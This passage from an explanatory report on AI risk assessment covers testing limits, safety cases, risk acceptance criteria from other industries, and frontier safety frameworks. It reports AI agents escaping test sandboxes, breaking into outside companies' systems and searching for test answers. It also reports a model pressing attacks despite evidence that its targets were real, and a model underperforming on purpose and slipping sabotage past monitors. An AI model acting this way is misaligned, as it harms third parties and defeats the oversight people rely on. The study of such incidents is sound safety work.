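Both the rule of three and these forecasts assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will later ask, an assumption a tester could easily break. In the insulin study, for example, if a developer wrote 10,000 questions that all mentioned a recent dose or meal, the AI might score almost perfectly, but the bound would not apply to questions from parents who forget to mention the last injection.

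Attackers deliberately break the assumption. A random sample of queries shows what happens when people ask in the usual ways, but an attacker rewords the query after each refusal and keeps whatever works. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who did not adapt in this way. Once someone posts a working query online, the failure rate measured beforehand no longer matters, because anyone can use that query as often as they like.

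Ordinary use changes too, especially as models can do new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company first released to a limited group of its staff. They saw failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI thinks the episode supports releasing models in stages and learning from each stage. This is a reasonable way to find unforeseen failures, but some users have to encounter them first, so it suits harms that people can reverse.

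Tests can also understate risk if a model recognises them and behaves differently in real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers designed that software to cheat, but a language model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, since test scenarios often contain clues such as invented company names. Suppose a model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, but fails once in 1,000 real uses. After 10 million clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million, which is more than 3,000 times too low. Further tests of the same kind would lower the bound and increase the error. The developer would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.

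### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In 2026 several developers found that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models to learn what they could do and which safeguards they would need when the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company relied on sandboxes, isolated computers on which the models run their code, and had checked that they worked. The tests did not use all the safeguards that protect its released products. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development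 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest, so the harm came from work it had ranked as less dangerous.

The agents got out of their sandboxes, exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send, and looked for test answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. METR, an independent AI research institute, found that about 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier reports had suggested one or two agents. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not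 know how significant it was.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and extended its monitoring to tests like these. It also reran the tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so the incident is a poor measure of the risk from the released product. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. However, it had used hindsight during the investigation to improve how well its monitors catch this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch something new.

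Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to TechSpot, the incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs. Someone reading the records of 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have had a 64% chance of finding none of the six.

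Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe.

At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September it had instead concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that it was real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Another model stopped as soon as it realised the target was real, but continued the attack in most replays.

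Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems, where the same models might behave better or might wrongly convince themselves that they are in a simulation.

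These break-ins give reason to doubt the assessments that the companies had relied on. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The break-ins do not show how dangerous Claude or ChatGPT is for an ordinary user. The models were attempting hacking exercises without their normal safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in everyday use.

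A faulty connection cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given it internet access. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions across the major AI companies.

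### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Tests alone cannot show that a risk is very low, so engineers in several industries combine them with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI companies produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

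The main claim about the insulin chatbot might be that it is safe enough for families registered at one hospital. The hospital could support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence. A formal proof could show that the filter never passes a dose above the limit, and tests could show how often the chatbot asks about the last injection. Records from a supervised trial could show how often nurses catch the remaining errors. The hospital would also have to explain why these claims together support the main one, and what happens if one of them is false.

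*Safety Cases* (2024) groups the arguments that a developer might make about advanced AI into four types:

- Inability: the model is not capable of causing the harm.
- Control: safeguards would stop the model even if it tried.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but will behave as intended.
- Deference: other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

An inability argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working once the model gains the ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. After the 2026 break-ins, developers of the most capable models can hardly make that argument, and have to rely on control or trustworthiness, which are harder to establish. OpenAI's sandboxes were a form of control, and Anthropic's auditing was meant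 to show whether its models could be trusted.

Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer says it has looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument. They also object that the hacking template supports one of its claims directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

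They also worry about "paper safety", in which writing the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision already made. They do not accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they praise the rigour of much of the testing. They want developers to identify hazards early, record how they addressed each one, and keep revising the safety case after release.

OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards this. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for success. Developers would then have to make the safety argument during development, when the Hugging Face incident began, rather than at release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)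 also warns that risks now emerge during development, and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

Part of the difficulty is that the method usually depends on knowing where and how people will use a system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, notes that engineers normally argue that a system is safe under defined conditions and intended use, and leave out deliberate attacks. The developer of a general-purpose model can't assume that people will use it only as intended and under defined conditions, or that no one will attack it.

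Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If regulators required one anyway, he thinks, commercial pressure and unsettled standards would probably lead auditors to approve dangerous models, and companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval". He would rather restrict the use of AI in AI research now, while people develop a science of risk assessment. His prediction about auditors is a judgment about incentives, and no regulator has yet tried such a scheme for frontier AI. But OpenAI itself describes safety cases as an aspiration, which supports his view that the method is not ready.

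A safety case can be useful even if it isn't good enough to prove safety, because writing one forces a developer to list its assumptions. A safety case for Anthropic's hacking tests would have had to state that the models had no internet access, and a reviewer could have checked this in minutes. The problem with OpenAI's tests would have been harder to catch this way, because its staff had checked the sandboxes and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

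## What makes a risk acceptable

A developer with a perfect safety case would still know only how much risk remains. To decide whether that risk is low enough, the developer needs a risk acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance. Engineers, economists and philosophers have proposed competing criteria, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same system. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies usually define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, whereas AI companies mostly govern themselves.

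### Fixed limits

The simplest criterion is a numerical limit on the risk. The best-known limits come from aviation and nuclear power, and people can easily misunderstand what they measure.

In aviation, the limit is one in a billion per flight-hour for each "catastrophic failure condition", not for crashes as a whole. Such a condition is a failure or combination of failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the limit to the 1960s, when British officials working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million for all such faults together. Adding up every fault proved impractical, so they assumed that an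 aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion. An earlier European text, *AMJ 25.1309*, describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. One failure condition exactly at the limit would cause 0.075 accidents on average, but 100 of them would cause seven or eight. The FAA does not treat the limit as a goal for accident rates. It also does not accept meeting the limit as sufficient proof of safety, and requires manufacturers to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

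Britain sets its nuclear limits on a particular person's risk of death in a given year. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats a yearly risk to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, and tolerable in between. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the same two figures "per plant-year" in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but the regulator's figures are for the risk to a person, not the risk from a plant. The scheme grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, whose 1986 report recommended official guidelines on tolerable risk, according to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 1992).

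A limit on each person's risk does not cap the number of deaths. If a product had a billion users and each faced a 1 in a million risk of dying from it each year, about 1,000 would die every year. ONR therefore has a separate measure for accidents that kill 100 people or more. It treats a site's total chance of causing one as unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year, and sets the lower level at 1 in 10 million a year.

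The regulator's documents differ on what the lower levels are for. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) describes them as objectives that new plants should aim for where reasonably practicable. The 2026 draft says they only mark where inspectors should stop pressing for improvements, and that nobody should treat them as targets.

The main objection to a fixed limit is that it gives a company no reason to remove a danger just below it, even if doing so would cost almost nothing. Applying a limit also requires an estimate of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may be tempted to produce low estimates. But they also point out that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it finds.

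### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In a passage that HSE quotes, the court added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

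According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, it would obviously be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

A calculation can help in harder cases. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure many more. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life, which gives an average of 0.005 deaths. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury to society at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, so eliminating the risk of explosion would be worth about £11,300 in prevented deaths. But costs can exceed benefits without being grossly disproportionate. For this plant HSE would allow a factor of up to about ten, so the company might have to spend as much as £113,000.

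Nobody has defined "gross". ONR cites a former head of HSE who suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. With a factor of two, the chemical company could stop at £23,000. Inspectors usually avoid such calculations by asking whether a company follows established good practice. HSE acknowledges that a new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the company has to compare risk and sacrifice from first principles. Developers of frontier AI are often in this position.

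ALARP also leaves open whether an activity should go ahead at all. A product may still be very dangerous after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. ONR therefore treats whether a risk is ALARP and whether it is acceptable as separate tests. A risk can be ALARP and still unacceptable, or broadly acceptable before the operator has made it ALARP.

### At least as good as the existing system

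French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent system already in service. Because the comparison is overall, designers can trade one danger for another. For example, a driverless metro line could have slightly more door accidents than a line with drivers if it had enough fewer collisions to make up for them.

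Under GAMAB, engineers don't have to put a price on life or justify a numerical risk limit, since the public already lives with the old system. But the old system may be a poor standard. If it killed people needlessly, the rule allows the new one to do so too, and if three times as many passengers use a new line at the same risk per journey, the expected number of deaths triples. GAMAB also can't be applied to a truly new technology, because there is nothing to compare it with. AI developers apply a similar rule when they compare a model with rival products.

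### Weighing costs against benefits

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is worth taking only if it saves more than it costs. At the chemical plant, a company could refuse a £50,000 measure that prevented deaths valued at £11,300, whereas ALARP with a factor of ten would require it. Cost-benefit analysis can also apply to a whole activity, which is acceptable if its total benefits exceed its total costs, including the harm.

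Economists commonly derive the value of a prevented death from what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. That figure is not the price of a particular person's life. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of such values so that departments treat similar risks alike, which could mean spending more on some dangers and less on others.

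Cost-benefit analysis is useful when money spent on one danger is no longer available for a worse one. Its main weakness is that it adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. Suppose a power station causes one death a year in a village and brings £10 million a year in benefits to a distant city. The UK Health and Safety Executive values preventing a death at about £2.3 million, so the station passes easily, even if the villagers get none of the electricity.

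### Risks that people already take

The American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring what risks are acceptable from what people already do. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electric power with estimates of their monetary benefits. He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so a new technology would be acceptable if its risk fitted the same pattern. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit.

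But people must know the risks and have alternatives for their behaviour to show what they accept. A family living beside a polluted road may not know how the air affects their health, or may be unable to afford to move. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Seventy-six participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies.

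The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relation to the benefits. However, they would accept more risk for greater benefits. They also wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, as Starr's figures suggested, and for risks that were new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic.

Their answers show that people can live with a risk for years while thinking it far too high. This undermines Starr's main assumption, even though seventy-six members of one organisation cannot represent a whole society and gave up nothing by telling a researcher that a risk should be lower.

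### Fair exposure and consent

None of these criteria requires anyone to ask the people exposed to a risk whether they accept it. A surgeon does ask, and a patient who understands the danger can refuse. Requiring everyone's consent would not work for a power station with 100,000 neighbours, because one refusal would stop the project. It would also end driving, since every driver endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

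The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can qualify, because most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from driving, deliveries and ambulances. The power station in the earlier example does not qualify, but it might if the villagers received cheap electricity and other places took a fair share of similar burdens.

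Engineers will object that "equitable" and "advantage" have no units of measurement. A company and a village could apply Hansson's rule honestly and reach different answers, and a designer could not use it to work out how thick to make a wall. The rule works better as a check on the other criteria than as a replacement for them. Regulators sometimes build concerns like Hansson's into numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

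### Aiming at zero

Many people prefer eliminating one risk entirely to reducing total risk by a larger amount. Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther (1993) asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the plans each prevented six cases. The third prevented only five but eliminated the risk at the site causing four, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others. Psychologists call this preference zero-risk bias.

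People will also pay extra to eliminate a risk entirely. W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber (1987) found that parents would pay $2.38 extra for an insecticide that reduced injuries from 15 to 5 per 10,000 bottles, and $8.09 extra for one that reduced them to zero. The parents would therefore pay more than twice as much to prevent the last five injuries as to prevent the first ten.

Wanting zero risk can be reasonable. Once a danger is gone, nobody has to monitor it, insure against it or argue about its size, and a completely clean site can become a playground. If these advantages are real, they should count in the comparison. In the waste experiment, however, eliminating the risk at one site meant one extra case of cancer every year.

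The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, made zero cancer risk a condition of approval for food additives. It bans any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The rule was defensible when scientists had no good way to estimate the danger of a trace of a carcinogen. As their methods improved, the rule began to block products whose risk was tiny. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin because it caused cancer in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and many people with diabetes relied on it, so Congress suspended the ban. The clause also kept out some new pesticides that were safer than the older ones farmers went on using, until Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996.

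In January 2025 the FDA used a matching clause for colourings to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3. The dye caused cancer in male rats, through a mechanism that the FDA said does not occur in humans. The ban probably did little for anyone's health, but consumers also lost little, because the dye only made food red and manufacturers had other dyes.

Sweden's Vision Zero policy, which its parliament adopted in 1997, makes zero deaths and serious injuries on the roads a long-term goal rather than a condition for allowing cars. It assumes that drivers will make mistakes and gives road designers the job of making those mistakes survivable. For example, engineers have put barriers between opposing lanes and replaced crossroads with roundabouts. Annual road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 229 in 2023, but other rich countries also made their roads much safer, so the policy cannot explain the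 whole decline. The Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik warned in 1999 that pursuing the goal at any cost could increase deaths overall by diverting money from other needs.

Vision Zero is useful because it requires designers to treat every death as a fault to investigate, but still lets them choose the measures that save the most lives. A ban on any risk makes sense when the product is worth little or has a safer substitute, as with the dye. It may also make sense when the harm would be irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability. Aiming for zero is irrational when removing the last trace of one risk uses money that would prevent more harm elsewhere, or when the rule keeps out a safer replacement.

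Nuclear engineers aim for a risk close to zero and must meet a standard of proof. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" accidents leading to large or early releases of radioactivity. This means showing either that such an accident is physically impossible or, "with a high degree of confidence", that the design makes it extremely unlikely.

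### One AI model under six criteria

Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. To apply the criteria using invented figures, suppose the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an acquisition, one acquisition in ten leads to an attack, and an attack kills 10,000 people in a country of 60 million. The model then adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack each year, or 0.1 deaths a year on average.

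Whether the risk is acceptable depends on which fixed limit is applied. Each resident's added risk is 1 in 600 million a year, far below the nuclear regulator's limit of 1 in a million. But the chance of an event that kills at least 100 people is exactly at the regulator's upper limit, and a second model like this one would push the total over it. The aviation limit is harder to apply because no regulator has said whether to count the hours the model is on the market or the hours people spend using it. The chance of an attack is about one in a billion per hour on the market, but far lower per hour of use.

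Suppose the developer could add a filter that prevented nine in ten of these attacks, at a cost of £1 million a year. At HSE's value, the prevented deaths would be worth about £204,000 a year. Cost-benefit analysis would therefore reject the filter, and would approve the model without it if its benefits to the country exceeded about £226,000 a year. ALARP with a factor of ten would require the filter, but with a factor of two it would not. (An attack would also injure people and disrupt the economy, so a full calculation would favour the filter more.)

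Under GAMAB, whether the model is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. It is worse than having only textbooks and search engines, but perhaps no worse than a rival's model already on sale. Because the rule covers overall safety, the developer might even argue that better medical answers make up for the added danger of an attack.

The model would probably be acceptable under Starr's method, since people already live with much larger involuntary risks than 1 in 600 million. The participants in Fischhoff and Slovic's study might well have objected, because the danger is new and potentially catastrophic, and the people exposed to it can't control it.

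For Hansson, a low probability of attack would not be enough to make the risk acceptable, because an attack could kill people who have never used the model and gain nothing from it. The developer would need to show that these people also benefit from a fair system of risk-taking, perhaps because the same technology brings them vaccines.

If an attack killed 10 million people instead of 10,000, each resident's added risk would rise to 1 in 600,000 a year, above the "broadly acceptable" level. The filter would prevent deaths valued at about £204 million a year and would now be required under cost-benefit analysis. Hansson would still ask what the people exposed to the risk get in return.

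## How AI developers set and judge their own limits

AI developers mostly set their own limits on risk, and they publish the rules they intend to follow in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these documents, reports that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and that four more made the same promise later. Twelve had published theirs when the comparison appeared.

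Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it could do enough damage to need special safeguards, and then whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. Developers' frameworks describe dangerous abilities in detail but are much vaguer about how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### Measuring ability instead of risk

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a developer might decide that no model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the developer strengthens a model's safeguards.

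Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. But they think nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Most companies have published capability thresholds that are not based on a risk threshold.

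Capability thresholds don't account for how many people try to misuse a model or how many of them get past its safeguards. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model to build a weapon, 1 in 100 of them gets past the safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 of those carries out an attack. The chance of an attack is then about 1 in 100 a year. If the model becomes cheaper and 10,000 people try, the chance rises to about 1 in 10. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, so that all of the original 1,000 people can remove the safeguards, there would be one attack a year on average. The model is equally capable in all three cases, so it meets the same capability thresholds.

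Capability thresholds are practical because testers can find out within weeks whether a model can break into a well-protected computer, whereas nobody can count the people who would like to use it for that. Capability also sets an upper limit on risk, because if a model can't help with an attack, it doesn't matter how many people ask. A developer whose model is well below every threshold can therefore release it without estimating any probabilities.

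That reasoning no longer holds once a model crosses a threshold. The developer then needs to know how much the safeguards reduce the risk and how much they should reduce it, and it can't learn either from a description of the model's abilities.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
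|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
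| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model during development as well, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do so from inside the company.

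The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible and measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be something that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. The insulin chatbot falls far outside this definition. So does political persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025 and now handles by setting rules for users and investigating misuse.

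OpenAI is cautious in judging whether a model has reached a given level of ability. It tests a version that almost never refuses requests, with the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

Under the framework, OpenAI may release a model at the High level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top management then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

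The company sets a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figure for the risk that may remain after all of them are in place. Two advisory groups could follow the same procedure and accept very different yearly chances of severe harm, one 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the clearer thinking about tests and safeguards. It similarly objected, however, that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

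As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk", and the new version allowed it to release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. The two rules are not directly comparable, although the old one seemed stricter. The old one rated the risk after safeguards, while "High" in the new one describes what the model can do without them. When OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, it lost its only published label for an acceptable residual risk.

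OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the EU. It covers harms of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, which is a much lower bar than the *Preparedness Framework* sets. An attack that killed 500 people would count under this document but not under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It judges what is acceptable by considering the model's level of ability, adding a safety margin, and assessing whether the safeguards are in proportion to the danger. Again, it gives no probability. However, it does commit to recording why it accepts a risk and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail, which a later reviewer could check.

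### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

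On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown, partly in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. Besides pausing one type of training for two weeks, the company had put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never previously paused any part of its development over safety. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

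OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and stated that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The model came out on 3 September.

The evidence for the Critical finding is strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary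 user account full control.

The evidence for the safeguards is harder to interpret. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help, a large improvement on the 59% refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 1 request in 12 still got past the model's refusals. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including classifiers that screen conversations and limits on who may use the most advanced hacking abilities. An estimate of the residual risk would have to combine all of these, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

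OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without any help from an attacker. Researchers gave models very hard hacking exercises that they could try to bypass by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. By the statistical rule of three, even 300 tests without an attempt would not rule out a true rate of 1 in 100.

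OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, disclosed a weakness in how the company monitors the model. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that Astra did this mostly when instructed to, and that overall it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding the monitoring that OpenAI relied on to catch whatever training had missed.

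It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. The *Preparedness Framework* required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but did not. In its defence, the company wrote stricter security requirements in August, stopped the work that failed them and resumed each part once it complied. But some work on Astra continued throughout, and OpenAI settled the requirements when it already had the model and wanted to release it. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance to avoid this situation.

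The threshold, which OpenAI had defined publicly more than a year earlier, gave the company a reason to delay a valuable product, spend heavily on monitoring and tell the public what it had found. It worked well as a warning, but OpenAI could not use it to judge when the danger had fallen far enough.

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. Even so, OpenAI used it to approve Astra two weeks later. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. No new version appears among the safety posts OpenAI listed from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research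 to release but does not replace the framework.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and models that act against their developers' intentions. According to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework connects these levels to assessments of risk before and after safeguards, and to a safety case. This separates a model's abilities from its residual risk more clearly than OpenAI's framework does, but DeepMind still judges for itself whether that risk is acceptable.

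Meta started from outcomes in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework. It described particular catastrophes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one. If so, Meta would stop development. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. A model that gives attackers only what they could get elsewhere would not meet the "uniquely enable" test, however dangerous that help might be.

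### Anthropic's Risk Reports

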